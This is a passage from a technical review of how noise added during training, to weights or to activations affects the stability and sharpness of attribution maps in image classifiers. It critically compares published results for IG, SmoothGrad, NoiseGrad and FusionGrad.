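| DeepLIFT | 0.7498 → 0.6134 | 0.8226 → 0.6674 | 0.7972 → 0.7130 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.3566 → 0.3230 | 0.3332 → 0.3236 | 0.3692 → 0.3302 |

The score fell by 17% to 22% for IG, 11% to 19% for DeepLIFT, 7% to 10% for saliency and 3% to 11% for DeepSHAP. If the map's length stays the same, the drop for IG on ResNet-50 is like reducing the angle between the original map and the changed one from about 34 degrees to 26, so the noise-trained network's maps still change considerably.

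The 12 results are not independent, because they come from three pairs of networks and anything peculiar to one pair could affect all four of its scores. If noise had no effect and either network in a pair were equally likely to score better, the noise-trained network would score better in all three pairs one time in eight. Jha and his co-authors describe repeating the scoring but not the training, and they give no measure of spread. Two ordinary ResNet-50s trained from different random starts might differ in their scores, and the experiment does not show by how much.

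The table has only one noise-trained score per network and method, although there were four noise levels. Jha and his co-authors do not identify which level these scores come from, and they say that they did not study how the score depends on the noise level. Studying this would have been a useful test, because if noise causes the improvement, the score should change in some regular way as the noise increases.

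They also do not explain how they trained the noise-free networks. If those were standard pretrained versions, part of the difference could come from the optimizer, learning rate or length of training.

### Sharpness and accuracy

Jha and colleagues used example images to show that the maps were sharper. In one, a green snake lies on a green background, and the snake is clear only in the noise-trained network's map. In another, DeepLIFT spreads attribution over both a hummingbird and a tree for the ordinary network but concentrates it on the bird for the noise-trained one. Both examples illustrate well what the method can do, but a few chosen images can't show how often it produces sharper maps.

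Jha and his co-authors show maps for a photograph of a digital clock at all four noise levels. They concluded that as the noise increased, the maps looked better and the network's accuracy fell. They give no accuracy figures, so readers cannot tell whether any noise level noticeably improves the maps without losing much accuracy.

The loss of accuracy also makes the stability results harder to interpret. A network that has learned less may compute a simpler function, and its maps could be more stable for that reason alone. To rule this out, the experiment would need to include a noise-free network with equally low accuracy.

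### Shaped noise

In 2022, Jha and colleagues added a third version of each network, trained with shaped noise, which is strongest on the features with the highest attributions. They analyzed 1,000 ImageNet images. Each cell in the table lists the scores for no noise, plain noise and shaped noise, in that order.

| Map | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-101 | ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.596 / 0.551 / 0.478 | 0.577 / 0.548 / 0.501 | 0.616 / 0.557 / 0.462 |
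| IG | 0.576 / 0.450 / 0.420 | 0.561 / 0.494 / 0.461 | 0.590 / 0.498 / 0.401 |
| IG with a noise tunnel | 1.036 / 0.983 / 0.866 | 1.433 / 1.426 / 1.408 | 1.443 / 1.443 / 1.440 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.729 / 0.613 / 0.554 | 0.777 / 0.667 / 0.643 | 0.775 / 0.713 / 0.546 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.363 / 0.323 / 0.318 | 0.344 / 0.323 / 0.316 | 0.379 / 0.330 / 0.321 |

Shaped noise has the lowest score in every row. However, the plain-noise scores that appear in both papers agree to three decimal places, apart from one difference in rounding, while the noise-free scores do not. Jha and his co-authors seem to have reused the plain-noise scores from 2021 and measured the others again. If so, the comparison between plain and shaped noise uses scores from two rounds of measurement.

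The noise-free scores give a rough idea of how much this matters, because they differed by up to 6% between the two papers even though the networks were nominally the same. For IG, shaped noise improved on plain noise by about 7% on ResNet-50 and WideResNet-101, barely more than that variation. The DeepSHAP gains were smaller than the variation, at 2% to 3%. On ResNeXt-101 the gains were 19% for IG, 17% for saliency and 23% for DeepLIFT, which are too large to dismiss as variation between papers.

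The 2021 results can be compared with the same 6% figure. Most of the improvements for IG and DeepLIFT are well above it, those for saliency are only slightly above it, and the 3% improvement for DeepSHAP on WideResNet-101 is below it.

Training a ResNet-50 with shaped noise took 38.7% longer than training without noise and 36.1% longer than training with plain noise, so plain noise added only about 2%. Recomputing the attributions presumably accounts for nearly all of the extra time, and Jha and his co-authors suggest doing it in parallel with the training.

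### What happens where the output is flat

Jha and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to how gradients behave on the flat stretch of the IG path. In their plots, only the shaped-noise network's gradients become small there and stop pointing in a common direction, so they mostly cancel and contribute little to IG.

The gradients' loss of direction is better evidence than their drop in size, because scaling down a network's output shrinks its gradients without changing their direction. The plots scale the output so that it ends at 1, but they show the gradients at their original size. A network with outputs ten times smaller would therefore have gradients ten times smaller in the plots, even though its map would look exactly the same.

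If noise steadies the gradients along the flat stretch, IG should benefit more than saliency, which uses only the gradient at the end of the path. The scores are consistent with this. Compared with no noise, shaped noise lowered the IG score by 27%, 18% and 32% on the three networks, and the saliency score by 20%, 13% and 25%.

In the plots, the ordinary ResNet reaches 95% of its final output about a tenth of the way along the path, but Miglani and colleagues found that ResNet-50 needed 38% of the path to complete 90% of its rise. They measured the rise from the baseline's score rather than from zero, which could explain some of the difference. The plots could also describe unusual images, since Jha and his co-authors do not state how many images they cover. The plots also include no curves for plain noise, so they cannot show whether the effect requires shaping the noise.

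Jha and his co-authors acknowledge that the method failed on saliency maps. In their example, the map was not visually sharp for either the ordinary network or the shaped-noise one. They suggest that saturation is the reason, and their curves support this. The saliency map comes from the end of the path, where the shaped-noise network's gradient is small and has no consistent direction. The saliency score on ResNet-50 still improved by 20%, so the maps there became more stable without becoming sharp.

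### Why did the noise tunnel score worse?

Averaging IG over noisy copies of the image raised the sensitivity score on the ordinary ResNet-50 from 0.576 to 1.036, although it usually makes the map look cleaner and worked well in Jha and colleagues' example, a photograph of a mosque. On the two larger networks, the scores were between 1.41 and 1.44 with or without noise training, about what two unrelated maps would give.

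This is the opposite of what Yeh and colleagues found. On ImageNet, averaging lowered their IG score from 0.93 to 0.48 and their gradient score from 1.16 to 0.59. They also proved that an averaged map changes no more than the original maps do on average:

$$\mathrm{Sens}_{\max}(A_k, x, r) \le \int \mathrm{Sens}_{\max}(A, z, r)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

Here $\mathrm{Sens}_{\max}$ is the largest change in a map within radius $r$ of the image, $A_k$ is the averaged map, and $k(x,z)$ is the weight of each nearby image $z$ in the average. The theorem assumes an exact average, but Yeh and his co-authors approximated it with 200 copies per map.

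A likely explanation for the discrepancy is random error from using too few copies. Captum's noise tunnel draws new noise on every run, so two maps of an unchanged image differ, and the sensitivity score counts that difference as a response to the perturbation. Jha and his co-authors do not report how many copies they used, but the default is only five.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let $m$ be the exact averaged map and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the random errors in two computed maps. If the errors have the same length and are unrelated to each other and to $m$, and $q$ is the length of an error divided by the length of $m$, then the score for an unchanged image is about

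$$\frac{\|e_1 - e_2\|}{\|m + e_1\|} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2}\,q}{\sqrt{1+q^2}}$$

| Error relative to the exact map, $q$ | Score for an unchanged image |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 1.41 |

A score of 1.036 corresponds to an error slightly larger than the map ($q = 1.08$). If that score came from averaging five copies, using 50 would reduce $q$ to 0.34 and the score to about 0.46, below the 0.576 for IG without averaging. Scores near 1.41 would mean that the error is much larger than the map. Scores can slightly exceed 1.41 because the software keeps the largest of several changes.

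Averaging may also make the problem worse. When gradients from different copies cancel, the exact map $m$ becomes shorter, so the same error is larger relative to it. The theorem does not cover this because it concerns the absolute change in the map, whereas Captum divides that change by the map's length.

Setting the radius to zero and computing the score again would be an easy test of the explanation. Any remaining score would have to come from the noise tunnel, since the image would no longer change. The 2022 paper does not report such a test.

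Two maps can look alike even when their score is what unrelated maps would get. For example, the maps (0, 1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) differ only at the third pixel, by 2, and each has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the relative change is 1.41. If the display shows absolute values, they look identical. So a noise tunnel could keep the bright area on the mosque while the signs of the values within it vary from one run to the next.

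### Later uses of the method

*ExplainIt!*, an online demonstration that Jha and colleagues presented in 2022, shows IG maps from an ordinary ResNet-50 and a noise-trained network side by side. Its gallery includes images that one network or the other classifies incorrectly. Users can also upload their own photographs and see both maps in less than a minute, so the comparison isn't limited to examples the developers chose. However, the accompanying paper repeats the ResNet-50 scores from 2021 and adds no new measurements.

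*Improving Robustness of Spectrogram Classifiers with Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (2024) applied the method to spectrograms of electrical signals, which are images that show how the frequencies in a signal change over time. The 10,000 spectrograms came from an experiment that injected 16 classes of waveforms into a building's wiring and recorded them with sensors at six locations. The study added noise to ConvNeXt, a newer relative of ResNet that also has skip connections, and set aside 15% of the images for testing.

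Unlike the two ImageNet papers, this study reports accuracy, which fell from 87.20% to 82.88% on the test images. Errors therefore rose by about a third. With roughly 1,500 test images, the drop is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. The study describes the loss as slight and as an expected trade-off for robustness.

To measure that robustness, it added increasing amounts of random noise to the spectrograms. Every accuracy in the resulting table is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that the test used a single batch of 32 images. Converted to numbers of correct answers, the results are:

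| Noise added to the spectrogram | Ordinary network, correct out of 32 | Noise-trained network, correct out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 24 |
| 0.15 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 |

The noise-trained network did better at six of the eight noise levels, but often by only one or two images. Even the largest gap, five images at a noise level of 0.25, could easily arise by chance in a sample this small. At the highest level, both networks did no better than random guessing among 16 classes. The results under adversarial attack are also limited by the small sample. Under the weakest attack, the ordinary network classified no images correctly and the noise-trained one classified 21.88% correctly, or 7 out of 32.

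There is even less evidence about the maps. The spectrogram study claims that attributions changed less in the noise-trained network but gives no sensitivity scores. In a figure comparing IG and noise-tunnel maps for the two networks, the noise-trained network's maps have more coherent bands. The study also computed a confidence score by altering features with high attributions and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. This score rose from 0.497 to 0.599 with noise training on correctly classified images, which suggests steadier predictions but not necessarily steadier maps.

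### Other kinds of training that stabilize maps

Even if noise training makes maps more stable, other methods may do it better or with less loss of accuracy. Jha and colleagues compared noise-trained networks only with ordinary ones and with each other, although by 2020 there was already evidence that adversarial training and curvature penalties also improve maps.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 on three image collections. To make the maps, they averaged gradients over 100 noisy copies of each image. The adversarially trained networks' maps were much sparser and mainly followed the outlines of objects. Zhang and Zhu judged this by eye, as in the noise experiments.

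They also deliberately undertrained an ordinary network so that its accuracy was similar to that of some adversarially trained ones. The noise experiments lack this kind of control. They then tested all the networks on pictures in which a style-transfer program had replaced the textures but kept the shapes. The table gives results for Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of objects. The last column counts only images that the network had classified correctly before the textures were replaced.

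| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy after the change of texture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.32% | 16.83% |
| Undertrained | 69.04% | 9.75% |
| Adversarially trained, small perturbations | 79.11% | 22.07% |
| Adversarially trained, large perturbations | 66.41% | 19.75% |

The undertrained network performed worst when the texture changed, so lower accuracy alone does not explain why the adversarially trained networks relied more on shape. With small perturbations, adversarial training reduced accuracy by only about four percentage points.

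Yeh and colleagues measured the stability of maps directly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training lowered the IG score from 2.05 to 0.16. Two maps of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so the 2.05 can't be right if the maps have length 1. Neither can the gradient score for the same ordinary network, which is 2.32. Elsewhere in the paper, the IG score for an ordinary MNIST network is 0.47, and 0.16 is still about two thirds lower than that. This result can't be compared directly with the 17% to 22% that Jha and his co-authors found on ImageNet, because the images and settings differ.

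Yeh and his co-authors also offer a reason for the improvement. For a classifier with two classes, if an attacker can move the input by up to $\epsilon$, the average loss under attack satisfies

$$\text{loss under attack} \le \text{ordinary loss} + \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f\| + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|\nabla^2 f(x+\delta)\|\Big]$$

They infer that adversarial training favors small, smooth gradients. This does not strictly follow, because reducing a quantity need not reduce its upper bound. For small attacks, the loss rises roughly in proportion to the size of the gradient, so training clearly pushes the gradient to shrink. It is less certain that training also pushes down curvature, which would make the gradient stable.

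Wang and colleagues penalized curvature explicitly. For ReLU networks, they approximate the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image as

$$H \approx W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)W^{\top}$$

where $W$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels and $p$ holds the class probabilities. Their penalty is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, which measures the curvature in the steepest direction. Training with noise on the image penalizes approximately the sum of all the eigenvalues of the same matrix, so the two methods are closely related. Noise in the hidden layers, as in Jha's networks, affects the input gradient only indirectly.

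Wang and his co-authors trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with this penalty and then attacked its maps for 500 images. By nearly every measure, the maps were much more robust to the attacks than an ordinary network's, and about as robust as those of an adversarially trained network. A third method, which directly penalizes changes in IG maps, did best but took longer to train and lowered accuracy more. The attacks search for the worst perturbation instead of sampling at random, so they are a harder test than the one Jha and his co-authors used.

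## What if the noise is added to the weights when the map is computed?

Adversarial training, curvature penalties and training with noise all produce a new network, so they can't help someone who needs to explain a network already in use. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, instead add the noise at the moment of explanation. Their method, also called NoiseGrad, leaves training alone and works with any attribution method:

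1. Multiply every weight of the trained network by its own random factor, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Compute the attribution map of the unaltered image with this perturbed network.
3. Repeat with new factors and average the maps.

With $\hat{W}$ for the trained weights, $E$ for the attribution method and $M$ for the number of perturbed networks, the result is

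$$E_{NG}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}E\big(x, f(\cdot\,; W_i)\big), \qquad W_i = \hat{W}\cdot\eta_i, \quad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise multiplies the weights, so larger weights change more. At $\sigma = 0.2$, a weight of 3 typically changes by 0.6, a weight of 0.1 changes by 0.02, and a weight of zero does not change. Bykov and his co-authors found that 25 to 50 perturbed networks were enough for good-looking maps.

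They choose $\sigma$ by its effect on accuracy. If $\mathrm{ACC}(\sigma)$ is the accuracy of the perturbed networks and $\mathrm{ACC}(\infty)$ is chance level, the relative drop is

$$AD(\sigma) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ACC}(\sigma) - \mathrm{ACC}(\infty)}{\mathrm{ACC}(0) - \mathrm{ACC}(\infty)}$$

and the rule is to raise $\sigma$ until this reaches about 5%. A ten-class network with 98.5% accuracy would fall to about 94.1%.

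FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image and averages the resulting maps. The main recipe halves the noise levels that SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad would use separately and takes ten draws of each. An appendix instead fixes the image noise at 10% of the pixel range and raises the weight noise until the two together reduce accuracy by 5%.

### Moving the boundary instead of the image

The idea came from the observation that SmoothGrad's recommended noise is strong enough to push images across the decision boundary, the surface where the network switches from one class to another. Bykov and colleagues hypothesize that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients from this boundary, where the class probability changes most steeply. If so, moving the boundary around a fixed image should have a similar effect. They call the two operations dual but do not prove it. The hypothesis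 fits probabilities better than logits, since a logit need not be especially steep at the boundary.

For one linear unit the duality is easy to check. Let the unit compute $z = w \cdot x$. Multiplying each weight by $1 + \epsilon_i$ changes $z$ to

$$\sum_i w_i(1+\epsilon_i)x_i = \sum_i w_i(x_i + \epsilon_i x_i)$$

which is what the original unit computes for an input with each $x_i$ shifted by $\epsilon_i x_i$. Take weights (3, −2.5) and input (1, 1), so that $z = 0.5$. Factors of 1.1 and 0.8 turn the weights into (3.3, −2) and $z$ into 1.3. The original weights also give 1.3 at the input (1.1, 0.8).

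The outputs agree but the maps differ, because the gradient of the perturbed unit is (3.3, −2) while the gradient at the shifted input is still (3, −2.5). For a linear score, averaging over $M$ draws reduces the difference to a random error of $\sigma|w_i|/\sqrt{M}$. SmoothGrad has no error in this case. Bykov and his co-authors saw this in a two-dimensional toy problem. Where the plain gradient was constant, SmoothGrad's was too, but NoiseGrad's varied slightly from point to point.

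With a ReLU after the unit, even the averages differ. Let $s = \sigma\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2x_k^2}$ be the spread that weight noise gives to $z$, and let $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ be the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution and density. With many draws, the NoiseGrad map tends to

$$w_i\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{s}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2w_i^2x_i}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{z}{s}\right)$$

Input noise that gives $z$ the same spread produces only the first term. In the example with $\sigma = 0.2$, SmoothGrad gives (2.22, −1.85) and NoiseGrad gives (2.37, −1.74). NoiseGrad has the extra term because a draw is more likely to switch the unit on if it strengthens the positive weight or weakens the negative one, and the map is computed from those altered weights.

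Weight noise is even less equivalent to input noise when one input feeds several units. Suppose $x = 1$ feeds two units, each with weight 1. Weight noise can turn their outputs into 1.1 and 0.9, but no change to $x$ can, because the two outputs are always equal when the weights are. In ResNet-18, a small residual network, the first layer turns 150,528 input values into 802,816 outputs, so almost no random shift in those outputs corresponds to any change in the image. Noise in later layers is even less like the effect of changing the image.

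If the network subtracts one of those two units from the other, its output is zero for every $x$, and SmoothGrad correctly returns a map of zero. Adding noise to the weights gives each perturbed network a small positive or negative slope. These slopes cancel when averaged, but a map that averages their absolute values would give a nonzero score to a feature that has no effect on the trained network's output.

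### Averaging over a posterior, and dropout

NoiseGrad also has a statistical motivation. Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over settings, called the posterior, which favors those that fit the training data and prior assumptions. The network averages its predictions over the posterior. Each setting gives its own map for the same image.

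The exact posterior is infeasible to compute for large networks, so researchers approximate it. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss to set its width. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout switched on after training and treats each random pass as a sample. NoiseGrad is cruder than either because its noise depends only on the size of each weight, whereas the exact posterior is narrow for weights that the data constrain tightly. Bykov and colleagues also make the distribution wider than the posterior to bring the boundary closer to the image. On a ResNet-18 trained on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with labeled objects, NoiseGrad maps nevertheless looked much like those from two versions of the Laplace approximation.

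Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove what an average over weights describes. For plain gradients and IG,

$$\mathbb{E}_W\big[E(x, f_W)\big] = E\big(x, \mathbb{E}_W[f_W]\big)$$

The average of the maps from many perturbed networks is the map of their average score, because gradients and integrals are linear. SmoothGrad's blur identity holds for the same reason. A NoiseGrad map therefore describes this average score, not the score of the trained network. As with SmoothGrad, the identity requires signed maps. *BayesGrad* (2018), an earlier method for networks that operate on graphs, took the length of each gradient before averaging over dropout samples, so its maps lack this interpretation.

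Averaging maps over a posterior does not always improve them. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* tested this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits pasted onto small photographs, using LeNet, an early convolutional network. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer. With dropout, averaging 100 maps lowered the share of positive attribution on the digit from 91.8% for the ordinary network to 91.4%. With the Laplace approximation, averaging raised the share from 84.6% to 85.1%. On images of lung tissue, averaging raised the score for locating cancer cells from 0.653 to 0.664, where 0.5 is chance.

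Other ways of combining the maps helped more. Taking the 95th percentile at each pixel, which marks a pixel as relevant if even a few sampled networks rely on it, raised the cancer score to 0.718. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) had already proposed using percentiles to show how much the sampled maps disagree, which an average can hide. For one picture of trousers, the dropout maps fell into seven clusters, which *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* interprets as different strategies for recognizing trousers.

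There is also some evidence that these maps are stable under attack. In an example from *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a Bayesian network's maps looked essentially the same before and after an attack on the image. But the attack had failed to change the prediction, so the example is little evidence of how stable the maps are when an attack succeeds.

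### What NoiseGrad and FusionGrad achieved

Bykov and colleagues ran their main experiment on the same kind of image, a digit on a random photographic background. The background is unrelated to the label, so a good map should favor the digit. They scored 256 of these images with a nine-layer residual network and 250 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18. The table shows the results for saliency maps.

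| Criterion | Images | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization (higher is better) | Digits | 0.732 | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.844 |
| | ImageNet | 0.548 | 0.688 | 0.685 | 0.747 |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | Digits | 0.341 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| | ImageNet | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.041 |
| Sensitivity (lower is better) | Digits | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
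| | ImageNet | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Sparseness (higher is better) | Digits | 0.627 | 0.531 | 0.579 | 0.572 |
| | ImageNet | 0.433 | 0.231 | 0.295 | 0.213 |

Localization is the share of the highest-ranked pixels that lie inside a box around the object. Faithfulness is the correlation between the attribution of random groups of pixels and the change in the score when those pixels turn black. Sparseness is the Gini index, which is high when a few pixels have most of the attribution.

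Most of the gain in localization comes from averaging of any kind. On the digits, SmoothGrad improved on the plain gradient by 0.095, and NoiseGrad added only another 0.009. On ImageNet, NoiseGrad did no better than SmoothGrad, although FusionGrad was clearly ahead. In a test of six networks on the digits, with a related localization score, NoiseGrad beat SmoothGrad on all six, but only by 0.001 to 0.022. When Bykov and his co-authors tuned both noise levels for the best localization, weight noise and input noise localized about equally well, which suggests that part of the original gap came from the choice of noise levels.

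The noise levels also complicate the ImageNet comparison. SmoothGrad worked best at 20% of the pixel range in most of the experiments, but its noise on ImageNet was set to 0.4758 in normalized units, about 10% of the full range. The 5% rule for NoiseGrad also has a weakness, because it was derived from the digit images, where localization peaked at about that drop in accuracy, and its success was then reported on the same dataset.

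The large drops in sensitivity also need careful interpretation, because the paper's formula measures the absolute change in a map without dividing by the map's length. Averaging shortens a map wherever gradients cancel, so the score can fall even if the map changes just as much in proportion to its length.

Bykov and colleagues write that any perturbation naturally reduces sparseness. Sparseness did fall for saliency maps, but for IG on the digits it rose from 0.764 to 0.810 with NoiseGrad and 0.820 with FusionGrad, and localization also improved. The paper has no usable figures for IG's faithfulness on ImageNet, because that column repeats the digit results exactly, including the standard deviations.

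NoiseGrad can also help with global explanations, which describe what a network has learned rather than why it classified a particular image a certain way. One such method, activation maximization, starts from an arbitrary image and alters it until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. With NoiseGrad, the method maximizes the unit's average response across many perturbed copies of the network. Bykov and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-18 for classes such as pugs and Persian cats, and found the resulting images more vivid and easier to recognize. The only evidence is the pictures, without measurements or a panel of viewers.

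### Later tests

Two later studies found smaller or less consistent benefits. For *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the NoiseGrad group, trained networks to recognize the decade of a simulated global temperature map. They set the weight noise by the 5% rule. In a fully connected network, none of the noise methods made maps significantly more robust than the plain gradient. In a convolutional network, SmoothGrad and FusionGrad made maps more robust, but NoiseGrad made them less robust. Faithfulness did not improve significantly in either network. In the fully connected network, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad made maps slightly sparser, and all three noise methods made the maps for different classes less alike, FusionGrad most clearly. The team notes that its robustness results disagree with earlier work and attributes this to the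 low signal-to-noise ratio in climate data.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) tested FusionGrad on 1,000 ImageNet images and three pretrained networks, one of them a vision transformer called PVT. The paper reports infidelity, which is the squared difference between the score change a map predicts for a perturbation and the actual change. It also reports a sensitivity score, which is divided by the length of the map. Lower values are better for both.

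| Network | Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Infidelity | 83.3 | 66.9 | 58.5 |
| | Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| VGG-11 | Infidelity | 100.1 | 52.0 | 38.7 |
| | Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| PVT | Infidelity | 8.9 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| | Sensitivity | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

FusionGrad had the lowest infidelity on all three networks, which supports the original claim about faithfulness. But its maps were less stable than SmoothGrad's on all three, and on VGG-11 they were also less stable than the plain gradient's. Random error is a likely reason, as with Captum's noise tunnel, because each map uses newly drawn noise in both the weights and the pixels.

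### Noise in the activations at explanation time

One could also add noise to a trained network's activations while computing a map, keeping the weights fixed and averaging the input gradients over many noisy passes. This would be the most direct extension of SmoothGrad to the inside of a network. Very little published work seems to test it with Gaussian noise.

For a single ReLU unit, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to $z$ gives the expected map $w_i\,\Phi(z/s)$. SmoothGrad with a matching spread gives the same map. NoiseGrad's extra term is absent because noise in the activations can switch units on and off but does not alter the weights that carry the gradient back.

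Dropout left on after training is a form of activation noise, so the digit experiment with dropout is a rare direct test of such noise. In that experiment, the average map located the digit no better than the ordinary map did. Because the network had been trained with dropout, the result may not apply to noise that was absent during training.

The closest recent work replaces the random draws with a formula. During an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU unit passes the gradient on unchanged if $z$ is positive and blocks it otherwise. Satkiewicz and colleagues point out that if $z$ varies like a Gaussian around its current value, the unit is on with probability $\Phi(z/\sigma)$. They use this probability in place of the hard switch, with the spread set to 0.6:

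| Value of $z$ | Share of the gradient in ordinary backpropagation | Share with the softened switch |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | nearly 1 |

They soften max-pooling in a similar way and do not change the forward pass, so predictions and accuracy stay the same. A map takes about one backward pass to compute and has no random error.

On ResNet-50, softening the switches lowered infidelity from 83.3 to 6.0 and sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.12. On VGG-11, it lowered infidelity from 100.1 to 16.3 and sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.21. Both networks have ReLU units. PVT has smooth activation functions, and Satkiewicz and his co-authors did not soften anything in it. They made a related change to its backward pass, which left sensitivity about the same, at 1.07. Combining softened switches with FusionGrad on ResNet-50 raised sensitivity from 0.12 to 0.36, which fits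 the view that drawing the weights at random adds instability.

These gains are far larger than any that NoiseGrad or FusionGrad achieved, but they are not quite evidence for activation noise. Satkiewicz and colleagues justify the formula as an average over nearby images, assuming that units vary independently. In a network with real activation noise, a disturbance in one layer also shifts the units in the next, and the softened backward pass leaves this out. The resulting map is therefore generally not the gradient of the trained network's score or of any average score. Infidelity also depends on the amount of softening, and was 25.5 on ResNet-50 with a spread of 0.3 instead of 0.6.

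### Comparing the three places for noise

| | Noise during training | Noise in the weights at explanation time | Noise in the activations at explanation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method averages | The training loss | Maps from perturbed networks | Maps from noisy passes |
| What the map describes | The retrained network | The average score of the perturbed networks | The average score under internal noise |
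| Cost | Training a new network, then an ordinary map | 25 to 50 maps, plus new noise for every weight | Many maps, or about one backward pass with softened switches |
| Accuracy | Can fall for good | Unchanged in use; perturbed copies lose about 5% | Unchanged in use; noisy passes may lose much more |

How long weight noise takes to compute depends on the hardware and the attribution method. With 100 samples on a GPU, Bykov and colleagues found NoiseGrad about 7.5 times slower than SmoothGrad for saliency and twice as slow for IG, because a ResNet-18 has far more weights than an image has pixels. On a CPU, computing the gradients took most of the time, and the two methods were about equally fast.

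Activation noise needs an equivalent of the 5% rule. Liu and colleagues found that noise can destroy most of a network's accuracy if the network has not trained with it, and the averaged maps would then explain a classifier that barely works.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing of a network's internal feature maps. It groups NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad as methods that reduce noise by aggregation, in contrast to methods that change the trained model. No experiment seems to have tested noise in all three places on the same architecture and images, so the sizes of the effects on a map are hard to compare.

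## Can sharpness be read off the map itself?

Jha and colleagues judged by eye whether their maps were sharp. A number computed from the map alone would be more objective. It would also take little work, because it needs no perturbed images or object outlines. Researchers have tried at least ten such numbers, and which map counts as cleanest often depends on the number used.

Three small maps make the measures easier to compare. Each has 16 by 16 pixels, with a value of 1 for bright pixels and 0 for dark ones:

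- The small square has 16 bright pixels in a 4×4 block.
- The scattered map also has 16 bright pixels, but no two of them touch.
- The large square has a bright 12×12 block, like the map of an object that nearly fills the photograph.

Most people would call both squares sharp and the scattered map speckled. A good measure should therefore give the two squares similar scores and the scattered map a clearly worse one.

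### Total variation

Goh and colleagues take the absolute values of a map, cap the top 1% and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. They then compute its average total variation, which is the sum of the differences between adjacent pixels divided by the number of pixels. Because of the rescaling, multiplying a map by a constant does not change its score.

For a map of ones and zeros, the sum counts the borders between bright and dark pixels. The small square has 16 such borders and scores 0.06, while the scattered map has 64 and scores 0.25. Total variation can therefore distinguish a compact object from speckle. But the large square has 48 borders and scores 0.19, which is closer to the speckle's score than to the small square's.

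Total variation is also the same for a crisp edge and a gradual one of the same height. The differences between neighboring values add up to 1 for both 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, although only the first would look sharp.

Goh and colleagues extended the measure to several scales. They blur the map slightly, shrink it by a factor of 1.5 and repeat until it is less than 30 pixels wide, which takes five rounds for a map 224 pixels wide. Speckle mostly disappears in the smaller copies, but large shapes remain. The score is the area under the curve of total variation across the scales. For DenseNet-121, the score was 1.52 for IG with a black baseline and 1.19 for SmoothTaylor with 150 roots and a noise level of 0.5.

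They then searched for the noise level that gave the smoothest map of each image, which lowered the area from 1.19 to 0.99. But the smoother maps were worse at ranking pixels. In the patch-replacement test, the area under the score curve rose from 21.20 to 22.14. On ResNet-152 it rose from 20.95 to 22.52, which removed most of SmoothTaylor's advantage over IG with a black baseline (22.87).

### Measures of concentration

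A sharp map has a quiet background, so most of its attribution should be on relatively few pixels. Several measures test for this.

**Maximum over mean.** Tests that remove pixels in order of attribution use only the ranking of the pixels, a weakness that Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. To show what the ranking leaves out, they multiplied one map by different coefficients and applied a softmax, which exaggerates the larger values. The ranking stayed the same, but the maps ranged from a broad glow to a narrow spot.

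One proposed measure of sharpness rescales a map to run from 0 to 1, then divides its largest value by its average. A high ratio means a narrow focus. For a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species, maps from six attribution methods had ratios between 4.04 and 8.54.

The ratio depends heavily on the single brightest pixel. If an evenly bright object covers a tenth of a map 224 pixels wide and the rest is black, the ratio is 10. Adding one stray pixel ten times as bright as the object raises the ratio to almost 100, even though the object now looks much dimmer on screen.

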